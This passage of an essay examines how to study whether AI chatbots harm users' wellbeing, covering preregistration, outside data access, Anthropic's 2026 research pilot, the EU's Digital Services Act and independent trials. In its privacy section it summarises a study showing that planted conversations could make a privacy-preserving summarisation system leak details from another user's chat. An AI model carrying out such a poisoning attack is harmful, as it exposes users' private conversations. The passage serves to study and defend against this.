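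The researchers announced their findings before any peer review, so the trial was not a registered report. If it had been, reviewers could have settled the analysis plan, and perhaps asked for a group without a chatbot, before the first participant joined.

### Gaps in registration at AI companies

Registration developed in fields where researchers usually have to recruit people and collect new data. AI companies can often do much of their research before filing a plan, and they can change the product afterwards.

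Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies can try out study designs in private. A company may therefore already expect the design it publicly registers before a study to give the result it wants. For example, a chatbot might make people lonelier only after three months. A company that had piloted both a six-week and a six-month trial would know this, and could preregister the six-week one. Recruiting new participants would correct for any luck in the pilot's result, but the trial would still be too short to detect the increase in loneliness.

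A company can run pilots before it registers a study, then choose the design most likely to favor its product. Companies could fix this by listing every related pilot in the registered plan, with its design and results. Reviewers could then ask why the company had chosen, for example, a study length of six weeks. A company might still leave a pilot out, but it would be making a false statement that an employee or a lawsuit could later expose.

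In usage-log studies, the company already has the conversations, so the date on a plan doesn't prove that the researchers wrote it before looking at the data. The simplest solution is to study conversations that haven't happened yet. A company could file its plan on 1 March, including the exact classifier and its questions, and apply the classifier to conversations from the first week of June. This would delay the study by only a few months.

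Researchers cannot use a future sample to answer questions about the past, such as whether a retired version of a chatbot harmed its users. An outside organisation could instead split the old logs at random, let the researchers explore one half, and withhold the other half until they had filed an analysis plan. This is a weaker safeguard than using a future sample, because the company may have analysed all the logs before handing them over.

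When a company registers individual studies, readers still cannot tell how many others it never registered. To solve this, the company would have to keep a public register of every study it begins on users' wellbeing. Technology companies constantly test small changes to their products, so the register would need a clear rule for which studies to include, such as any that measure mood, loneliness, dependence, delusions or self-harm. An outside auditor could compare the entries with the company's internal research approvals and its payments to survey firms.

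Companies will object that a register would give away their plans for new products. They could keep the details of an entry sealed for a year, as long as its date and general topic were public from the start. Readers would then know whether a reassuring paper was the company's only study of loneliness or one of five.

The product may also change during a trial. The company can prevent this by freezing one version of the model for everyone in the trial, along with its hidden instructions and features such as memory. If the company discovers a dangerous fault, it should still fix the fault, record the date, and follow a rule in the plan for analysing the data from before and after the fix. The company may have replaced the frozen version by the time the results appear, but the results will still be useful if the new version shares the features that mattered.

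Peer review is slow, so a company may release a new model while reviewers are still considering the plan. Reviewers could approve a plan to test whichever version is the default on the day the trial begins, and the company would then freeze that version.

Finally, a well-designed plan can still address a poor question. A company could submit a registered report on whether people feel more organised after using its chatbot, and the journal could not make it study dependence instead. Outsiders would have to choose some of the questions. A company could invite proposals from researchers, clinicians and users, let an independent panel select one each year, and publish the proposals it refused to study.

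### A registered report for a chatbot trial

The plan below outlines how a company could test whether regular use of its chatbot makes people lonelier. The control group could play word games, which *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* showed to be practical. That trial had 183 participants, but this one would need far more.

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Using the chatbot for 20 minutes a day makes people lonelier over six months |
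| Participants | Adults who rarely use chatbots and are not in a mental health crisis |
| Comparator | Word games for 20 minutes a day |
| Product | One frozen version of the chatbot |
| Primary outcome | Score on a standard loneliness questionnaire after six months |
| Smallest effect that matters | An increase of 0.1 standard deviations |
| Size | 1,570 people in each group who complete the trial |
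| Main analysis | Everyone stays in the group chance assigned them to, with no adjustment for time spent |

The smallest effect that matters is the most important number in the plan, because it determines when the company can say that it found no important harm. If 100 in 1,000 people would otherwise score as lonely and scores follow a bell curve, a 0.1 standard deviation increase in loneliness scores would raise that number to about 119. Although this change is small for each person, it would mean many more people scoring as lonely if the product had a billion users.

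For a trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest effect that matters, in standard deviations. The formula uses the same significance threshold and chance of detection as the earlier one for rare harms. With d at 0.1, the trial needs 1,570 people in each group. If the dropout rate matched that of the MIT and OpenAI trial, the company would have to recruit about 4,100 people per group. Adjusting for participants' initial loneliness would make the estimate more precise, so the trial would need fewer people.

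A company could save a lot of money by setting the threshold at d = 0.3, since it would then need only 175 people in each group. But an increase that large would raise the number of lonely people from 100 to about 163 in 1,000, and most readers would consider that a serious harm. The company should not choose the threshold alone. Clinicians and people who have experienced severe loneliness could propose one, and the journal's reviewers could reject it if it were too lenient.

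The plan should also state which conclusion each possible result would support. With 1,570 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.07 standard deviations on either side of the estimated difference between the groups.

| Estimated increase in loneliness | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −0.07 to 0.07 | Any increase is probably too small to matter |
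| 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 | Inconclusive |
| 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.17 | The chatbot made people lonelier |

The difference in the middle row is not statistically significant, so a company without such a plan could report no evidence of harm. This plan would require the company to call the result inconclusive, because the data are compatible with an increase larger than 0.1.

The trial also needs a rule for stopping early if the chatbot seems to be hurting people. An independent board with no company employees could compare the number of mental health crises in the two groups after three months. It might stop the trial if a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than 1 time in 100. For example, if eight people in the word-game group had had a crisis, the trial would stop if 24 or more had in the chatbot group. Staff would help any participant in crisis straight away, whatever the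 totals.

This rule would catch only a large increase in crises, and a trial of this size could easily miss a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000. Making the rule more sensitive would increase the risk of stopping a harmless trial because of bad luck.

Only the board should be able to end the trial because of its early results. The company would not see those results while the trial was running, so it could not stop the trial over findings it disliked. If the board stopped the trial, the journal would publish whatever data existed.

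## Giving outside researchers access to the data

Readers can compare a finished study with its registered plan, but they still have to trust that the company supplied complete data and counted it correctly. Outside researchers need to see the data to check this. In medicine, researchers with such access have overturned published results, and AI companies have recently begun to offer limited access.

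### Hidden records on two drugs

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, paid for Study 329, a trial of its antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents with depression. The researchers reported in 2001 that the drug was effective and generally well tolerated. New York State sued GSK in 2004 over its handling of such trials, and the settlement required the company to publish summaries of its results. GSK later also let researchers apply to see anonymised patient records.

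In 2015 Joanna Le Noury, Jon Jureidini and five colleagues published a reanalysis, *Restoring Study 329*, in the BMJ. Patients on paroxetine had improved by an average of 10.7 points on a depression scale and those on a placebo by 9.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 2001 article counted 265 adverse events among patients taking paroxetine, but the company's own report on the trial listed 338. The team also found cases of suicidal thoughts and behaviour under the heading "emotional lability", which most readers would take to mean mood swings.

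Le Noury's team had to read patients' records to find those cases, because a table that only counted emotional lability could not show them. GSK displayed the records through a remote desktop that did not allow printing, and reading a third of them took about 1,000 hours. Two members of the team had a competing interest because they had worked for lawyers suing GSK, but other researchers could apply to see the same records and check the team's work.

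The dispute over the influenza drug Tamiflu began in 2009, when the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi questioned a Cochrane review's finding that the drug reduced complications such as pneumonia. The finding rested on an article that pooled ten trials by the drug's maker, Roche, eight of which had never appeared in a journal. Governments were stockpiling Tamiflu at the time. Cochrane's reviewers asked Roche for the full trial reports but did not receive them all until 2013.

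The Cochrane team's 2014 review found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and caused nausea and vomiting. It found no reliable evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions. A year later, Joanna Dobson and three colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in the *Lancet*, using patient data from Roche and funding from a foundation that had a Roche grant. They found fewer hospital admissions with Tamiflu among people with test-confirmed influenza, whereas the Cochrane team had counted everyone who took the drug. Access to the data did not settle the argument, but readers can now see that it is partly about which patients to count.

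Researchers waited four years for the Tamiflu reports, and the reanalysis of Study 329 appeared 14 years after the original article. A chatbot would go through many versions in either period.

### What each kind of access lets outsiders check

Suppose a company reports that 2,000 of 100,000 conversations, or 2%, show emotional reliance on its chatbot. If outside researchers have only these totals, they can check little more than the arithmetic. If the company runs queries for them, they can find out whether the rate is higher late at night. In a secure room where they can read records but not copy them, they could check whether the labels fit 200 flagged and 200 unflagged conversations. If they can experiment on the live product, they could switch off the chatbot's memory for a random half of a group of volunteers and see whether reliance falls.

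| Kind of access | What outsiders can check | What they must still trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | Whether the conclusions follow from the numbers | The sample, the categories and the labels | OpenAI's figures on users in crisis |
| Queries run by the company | The answers to their own questions | The sample and the labels | Anthropic's 2026 pilot |
| Secure room with raw records | Whether the labels are right | That the records are complete | The reanalysis of Study 329 |
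| Live experiments | Whether a change to the product affects its users | That the company made the agreed change and no others | Meta's 2020 election project |

The table ranks access by what outsiders can learn, but it also matters who controls it. The US drug regulator's Sentinel system answers queries about the safety of medicines without releasing anybody's health records. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns for safer technology, suggests it as a model for AI data. But Sentinel's data is held by hospitals and insurers, which do not make the drugs. A chatbot company that answers queries about its own product has much more reason to care about the result.

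### Meta's 2020 election project

Before the 2020 US election, Meta let a group of academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram with users who had agreed to take part. The study described earlier, of people who left Facebook for six weeks, was part of this project. Meta did not pay the academics, and they had the final say over their papers' content. The company could not block a paper for findings it disliked.

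Meta kept control in other ways. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, both academic leaders already had ties to the company, and they could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data project. Every experimental design also needed Meta's approval, and Meta employees handled the raw data.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. Both judgements can be right, because academics who can write freely about the experiments a company allows still cannot run those it refuses.

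In 2024 a dispute broke out over one of the experiments, which had compared Facebook's usual algorithm-ranked feed with a chronological one. People with the usual feed saw less material from untrustworthy sources, and switching feeds had no significant effect on political polarization. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment to limit misinformation around the election.

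Bak-Coleman and colleagues count 63 temporary measures and compare them to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures the pollution. They add that the journal's editors and reviewers could not take the measures into account because the paper did not disclose them. However, newspapers had reported some of the measures in 2020, and the academics defended their findings.

The changes matter even in a randomized trial. Suppose 10% of posts in the time-ordered feed are misleading, compared with 12% in the usual feed, and emergency measures during the election cut the usual feed's share to 6%. The experiment would correctly find that the usual feed had fewer misleading posts in those weeks, but readers would be wrong to conclude that it normally does. For the same reason, academics testing a chatbot would need a version that stays fixed during the study or a full record of the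 company's changes.

Companies can also supply faulty data by accident. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that researchers in Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for a dataset. They had already published several papers when it emerged that nearly half of the relevant users were missing. There is no sign that Meta left these users out deliberately, but the researchers had no other data to check the dataset against.

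Even complete data can leave out the most important information. Four research teams are studying teenagers' wellbeing with Meta data through the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, but they are not allowed to ask what content the teenagers saw. Meta's internal research found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside teams could not detect such a difference from their data.

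### How Anthropic's pilot worked

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude conversations. A Stanford team is studying how people work with AI, an Oxford team is studying users' feelings, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, is studying how much time programmers save. Anthropic believes these are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

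Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the procedure. Each research team wrote its own questions, such as whether Claude pushes back on the user at any point. Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per team. Anthropic's system tallied the answers or grouped similar ones, and dropped any group with too few people or conversations. The researchers received the tallies and short descriptions, but never the text of a conversation.

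The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The groups could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic reviewed their drafts and asked the groups to correct some of their descriptions of its method. It also published the data each group received, so other researchers can reanalyse the data.

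These terms are better than those in Coca-Cola's research contracts, which let the company end a study without giving a reason. The groups could also ask questions that Anthropic had not thought of, which partly addresses the problem of companies choosing what to study. But Anthropic chose the groups, partly because it already had relationships with them. It also paid for the analyses, although a Stanford grant supported the Stanford study.

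The Center for Humane Technology argues that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results. The Center has its own interest, since it advised the lawyers for a family suing OpenAI over their son's suicide. Its argument is still plausible, because Anthropic is deciding whether to expand the programme and the three groups may want to take part again.

### What the Stanford and Oxford teams could not check

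Anthropic removed or edited some results before sharing them. These results covered 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in the Oxford study and 2.96% in METR's. The company says it shared most evidence of misuse and held back only descriptions of how people had got around Claude's safeguards. It told the researchers which results it had changed and why.

The Stanford paper gives a different impression. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* that the conversations Anthropic removed, fewer than 5% of the total, had not complied with its usage policies. Someone who read only this paper might think that all the rule-breaking conversations were missing.

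Removing a few per cent of conversations can matter a great deal in a study of rare harms. In a set of 250,000 conversations, 4% is 10,000, while severe reality distortion would occur in only about 190, based on the rate of about 1 in 1,300 that Anthropic had earlier found. People who work to get around a chatbot's safeguards could plausibly be at higher risk, so removing their conversations might remove many of the worst cases.

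Anthropic also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions, because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had made them misleading. That may have been scientifically right, but it had nothing to do with privacy. The company could have shared the answers with a warning and let the Oxford team decide whether to use them.

The researchers could not check Claude's answers against the conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose text they could read. For each question, the Stanford team compared Claude's answers with its own on ten conversations. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, and the team reworded the questions until all the answers matched.

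Ten conversations are too few for a reliable test. A question that Claude answers correctly only three times in four would still score ten out of ten about 6% of the time. Rewording the question to suit those ten conversations makes a perfect score much more likely. Anthropic also found that some questions that worked on WildChat, where casual and creative chats are common, gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Unlike Anthropic's own researchers, the outside groups could not spend several weeks refining a question on Claude data.

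Claude's errors do not always favour Anthropic. The company warns that Claude tends to assume the worst when it describes groups of conversations, for example by calling ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". It advises researchers not to use these descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. The warning is reasonable, but it means that outsiders who found an alarming pattern would have trouble proving it was real.

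The studies also did not follow users over time. Each drew a random sample of conversations from April and May 2026, so none could show whether someone who confided in Claude in April was lonelier by May. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy protections before supporting such research.

### What the pilot has found so far

In the Oxford team's early results, as summarised by Anthropic, people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Eccentric behaviour from Claude was associated with more intellectual engagement, and simple helpfulness was associated with satisfaction. The relationships between states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment closely resembled those in a separate study of ordinary internet browsing.

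These are correlations within conversations. Claude may cheer people up by being warm, or cheerful people may get warmer replies. Claude also rated both the user's feelings and its own behaviour from the same text, so a friendly tone on one side could have influenced both ratings. Anthropic notes that its original tests of the system did not cover judgements of users' emotions, so the accuracy figures from those tests do not support such results.

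The Oxford paper does not appear to be out as of early December 2026, and Anthropic still lists both it and METR's paper as unfinished. Until the Oxford paper is published, readers cannot see how the team measured feelings or how strong the correlations are.

The Stanford paper, which came out in November, concerns work rather than wellbeing, but it has already shown one advantage of letting outsiders publish their own account. Anthropic wrote in its summary that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of Claude conversations. Shao and colleagues report 56% of the conversations they could assess, and say that another 34% of conversations contained no task to assess. If that 34% is a share of all conversations, people delegated consequential tasks in only about 37% of them. Anthropic's wording is probably an accidental error,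 but readers could not have noticed it from the summary alone.

### Conversations that users donate

Researchers can get chatbot data from a company's users instead of from the company. Under EU data protection law, people can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, including their chatbot conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people this way. Users can also sell their histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini conversations that a data firm had paid people to share.

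Donated chat histories let researchers do several things that Anthropic's pilot did not allow. Researchers can read the conversations, follow the same person for months, give that person a loneliness questionnaire and compare rival chatbots. No company can remove an embarrassing result.

The main weakness of donated data is that donors are unusual. In the ChatGPT collection, 60% of donors preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information. Many people also refuse to donate. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) drew on an earlier survey of 303 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. Of these, 167 agreed to share their conversations, but 37 sent only screenshots, which left 130 people, or 43% of those surveyed. Those with the most intimate conversations may have been the least willing to share them.

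Some organisations collect data specifically from people who have come to harm. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that supplied some of the chat logs for Jared Moore's research on delusions, had almost 450 stories by June 2026, according to Mills Rodrigo. Its founder estimates that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with somebody seeking therapy. He acknowledges that the people who come forward are not a random sample.

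Researchers at King's College London analysed 185 of the organisation's survey reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026). The organisation removed identifying details before sharing the data and was not paid for it. Two clinicians coded each report, and a third settled disagreements. Analysing such reports is a good way to learn what these crises have in common, but it cannot show how many users have one.

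A random sample of 300 data donors, like a small trial, would probably include nobody with a crisis that affects 1 user in 1,000. Measuring how common such crises are requires a much larger sample, and companies have enough data to draw one.

Researchers who use WildChat, the public collection of conversations that Anthropic's partners used, don't have to recruit donors for each study. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT and collected their conversations anonymously in return. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle social situations, uses a public version that leaves out conversations flagged as toxic and those identified as coming from minors. Publishing those conversations would have been irresponsible, but researchers who study harm to teenagers need them. The Center for Humane Technology adds that much of WildChat comes from obsolete models.

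### ChatGPT and the EU's Digital Services Act

European law may soon require OpenAI to give some researchers access to data. The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, with extra duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 requires these large services to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks", which include harm to users' mental wellbeing.

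On 31 August 2026 the European Commission decided that ChatGPT counts as one of these large services, in the category of search engines (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT now falls under the act's strictest rules, but OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, its duty to share data with researchers has not yet begun.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duty will cover. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the decision rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU. Many conversations never involve a web search, and *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the designation leaves these largely uncovered. For example, the act should apply when somebody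 asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if they go on to discuss whom to vote for.

This could exclude most of what wellbeing researchers want to study. Somebody who confides in ChatGPT every night is using the chat function and may never search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. OpenAI would have good reason to contest that argument, but if regulators accept it, researchers could probably ask for data on such conversations.

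Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. One covers data that anyone can already see on the service, which is little help in studying private conversations. The other is open to "vetted researchers" and also covers non-public material, such as internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. A vetted researcher might therefore be able to request a company's unpublished studies of its users' wellbeing, which would be the closest equivalent to the files Turner's team used to find missing antidepressant trials.

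National regulators vet the researchers, so the company cannot pick people it already knows. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure (European Commission, 2025). The company can suggest how to provide the data, but under EU rules the regulator decides (EUR-Lex).

The vetted route opened in October 2025, but by May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and obtained no data, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). In *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026), one team describes applying for TikTok data on the first day and waiting until 19 February for an answer. The regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria, including proof of the team's independence from commercial interests, although two members had taken part in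 a pilot of the process.

There has been some progress since. Vermeulen and Lemoine reported in September that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, was using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. But even a successful request gives researchers only data that already exist. For example, no regulator can make OpenAI share users' answers about loneliness if the company has never asked them about it.

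### Privacy

Privacy is the best reason for a company to refuse access. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, often because they don't want another person to know. They also write about friends and relatives who have never agreed to have their information shared. If users thought academics might read their conversations, some of those who most need help might stop asking for it.

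Removing names does not necessarily make a chat history anonymous. A long history might mention that the user is a nurse with twins in a small town whose husband has just lost his job, and a neighbour could identify her from that. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI mental health support based partly on donated histories, warns that such records may still identify people after researchers have removed the obvious details. The histories most useful for studying wellbeing are therefore also the hardest to anonymise.

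Researchers have also betrayed users' trust. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's personality quiz collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and the data ended up with a political consultancy. Social media companies then restricted researchers' access. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Facebook cited privacy when limiting what academics could see, while giving less restricted data to private companies for free.

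To test the privacy of its pilot, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London the results it planned to publish, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to identify users or learn something private about them. The team failed to do either. It linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project, but not to any person or organisation. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in each group.

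The Imperial test is good evidence that an outsider cannot easily identify people from the published results, but it does not cover somebody who tampers with the data beforehand. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed on a local copy of Anthropic's system that an attacker who planted conversations could sometimes make the system reveal details from another person's chat. They used artificial medical conversations, so they exposed no real patients. One of the three works at Google, a competitor of Anthropic, but the weakness they describe could affect similar systems at other companies.

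Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, partly because the company announces the sampling dates only after a study is over. Chance also protects users. If people had 250 million conversations with Claude during the sampling period (an invented figure), each conversation would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in a sample of 250,000. Annamalai and his co-authors reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study in advance, and that privacy should not depend on an attack being inconvenient.

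The remaining privacy risk from publishing totals seems small enough to accept, especially with a larger minimum group size. Letting outsiders read ordinary users' conversations without asking them is harder to justify. But the protections that make the totals safe also prevent researchers from checking Claude's labels or following a user over time, so better summaries alone cannot resolve the conflict between privacy and outside research.

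Asking users for permission would resolve much of the privacy problem. A company could invite 100,000 randomly chosen adults to share their conversations for a year and fill in regular questionnaires, while a university kept the records in a secure room. Participants could withdraw at any time and exclude any conversation. If 10,000 agreed, researchers could read what people wrote, check a classifier's labels and see who became lonelier.

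The volunteers would still differ from the people who declined, but the company could publish a few summary figures for both groups. If volunteers used the chatbot for an average of 20 minutes a day and those who declined used it for 12, for example, readers would know that the study had too many heavy users, and researchers could adjust for it. It would be harder to adjust for differences that the company's logs do not record, such as how ashamed people are of what they tell a chatbot.

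## Independent replication and independent funding

Outside researchers with access to a company's data can check how the company counted, but the company still designed the study. A new study costs more and takes longer, but it can show whether researchers get the same result without the company's involvement.

### Three ways to check a result

A reanalysis applies new calculations to the original data. A direct replication repeats the original design with new participants, and a conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different design. The table shows what outsiders could learn from each method if a company reported that four weeks of using its chatbot did not make people lonelier.

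| Method | What outsiders would do | Bias it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Recalculate the result, for example without adjusting for time spent | Outcome switching, spin and convenient statistical choices | A weak comparator or missing data |
| Direct replication | Run the same four-week trial with new people | A lucky result that the company picked from several | A harm that takes longer than four weeks |
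| Conceptual replication | Follow people for a year, or ask some users to stop | A design or measure that favours the company | Why the two results differ, if they do |

### What outside trials have found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has run or helped to run two of the largest trials of chatbots and wellbeing. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a friendlier chatbot is better or worse for people. They made five versions of Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download, by adjusting its internal calculations. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the versions and to conversations about either personal matters or UK politics.

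After four weeks, people with the warmer versions had about the same emotional health as people with the colder ones. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but very small average effects. But the warmer versions increased attachment. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

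*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested a single 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some participants asked about their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice. That group's wellbeing was slightly lower than the control group's right after the conversation, but there was no clear difference by the follow-up. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies, so the product they tested was somewhat safer than the ordinary GPT-4o.

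*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which participants had 12 conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. People with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. Their mood was no different, and they spent about as much time with other people.

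The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial at the university. Each day for two weeks, first-term students either texted a fellow student they did not know, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence diary entry. The chatbot did no better than the diary, and only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

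Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, and a difference remained two weeks after the break ended. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help that they would normally have sought from AI. There was no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing.

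This trial answers a question that the MIT and OpenAI trial could not, but its result needs checking. In the two-week group, 86% finished, compared with 74% in the other group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The researchers got similar estimates after adjusting for this. Participants also knew how long they had to give up AI, and the bonus was $80 for the longer break and about $6 for the shorter one.

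The result is also statistically fragile. Its p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.10, a direct replication with another 625 people would have only about a 59% chance of finding a significant difference, so a failure to find one would be weak evidence against the effect. An 80% chance would require about 1,000 people, or about 4,100 if the true effect is half as large.

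| Trial | Participants | Length | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Four weeks | Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults | One conversation, with a follow-up after two to three weeks | The UK AI Security Institute, with two researchers who list the company Limbic AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | Three weeks | Oxford and Stanford researchers with money from public bodies and foundations |
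| UBC | 296 students | Two weeks | University of British Columbia |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US users of ChatGPT | Two weeks | Stanford-led team with university and US government money and an OpenAI grant |

The study in the last row is hard to classify as independent, because one of OpenAI's mental health grants helped to pay its participants. Zhao and colleagues state that they chose to study ChatGPT before they received the money, and that OpenAI had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. OpenAI's call for applications did not list the effects of regular use among its sample topics, so it counts in favour of the grants that one helped to fund a study that examined those effects and reached an unwelcome result.

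### AI use and depression

Surveys can include many more people than most trials. In January 2026 the psychiatrist Roy Perlis and his colleagues published *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people. Those who used generative AI every day had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Because surveys don't randomly assign people to use AI, this one could not show whether AI use had caused the depression.

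In May the team published a more careful test, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). It used target trial emulation, which treats survey data as far as possible like data from an experiment. Researchers describe the randomized trial they would ideally run, then select the survey respondents who would have qualified for it. Here, the treatment group were people who used AI at least several times a week. Because they had not been randomly assigned to do so, the researchers weighted the data to make the groups more alike. If frequent users tend to be younger, for example, each young person in the comparison group counts for more.

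Frequent AI users' depression scores changed by 0.18 points less than other people's, on a 0-to-27 scale. The difference was not significant, and the confidence interval (−0.94 to 0.59) makes an average increase of more than about 0.6 points unlikely. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the team's conclusion that earlier findings "may have arisen from confounding", meaning other differences between users and non-users could explain them.

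The null result also has limits. Only 16% of the 19,099 people in the first survey answered a later one, and weighting can correct only for differences that the survey recorded. The study counted all generative AI use, including for work, and its data end in January 2025. It also began with people who were already using AI, so their starting scores would include any depression AI had already caused. The team adds that it cannot rule out large effects in a very small group.

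### Do company and outside findings differ?

Company and independent researchers mostly agree on the few questions both have studied. Anthropic's finding that how people use AI matters more than how much they use it suits the company, but it has some outside support. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of users of the chatbot service Character.AI, found that those who used chatbots for companionship reported lower wellbeing, while heavier chatbot use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. Zhao and colleagues found that people who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from the break, although people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer did. The Character.AI and Anthropic results are only correlations.

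Company-linked and independent studies also report similar results on the effects of a chatbot's manner. The revised paper on the MIT and OpenAI trial reports no significant effect from the version of ChatGPT used, and Kirk and colleagues found no significant effect of warmth on emotional or social health.

Company and government researchers have both studied personalisation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships. Growing familiarity changed how close people felt to the chatbot more than personalisation did. Kirk and colleagues found no effect of memory on emotional or social health, while Luettgau and colleagues found that a chatbot with personal information led to slightly higher wellbeing than one without it.

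There is more disagreement about short-term mood. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that users' messages were slightly more positive by the end of a conversation. Kirk and colleagues also found that warmer chatbots improved mood straight after a conversation, but the boost shrank over the month and brought no lasting benefit. A company that measured mood only at the end of each conversation would have seen the improvement but missed the lack of lasting benefit.

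These comparisons are too few to measure a sponsorship gap. Suppose 50% of outside studies and 65% of company studies had reassuring results, matching the ratio of 1.3 in the drug and nutrition reviews. Using the earlier formula for comparing two percentages, researchers would need about 167 studies of each kind to detect the gap reliably. Even for a ratio of 1.6 (50% versus 80%), they would need 36 of each. There are perhaps a dozen comparable trials of general chatbots and wellbeing.

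Research on chatbots designed to treat mental health problems is further along. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, by Sohn, Ha and colleagues, found 39 randomized trials that measured depression or anxiety. Even if those trials were split evenly by type of funder, there would be too few to detect anything but a very large difference in results between the two groups.

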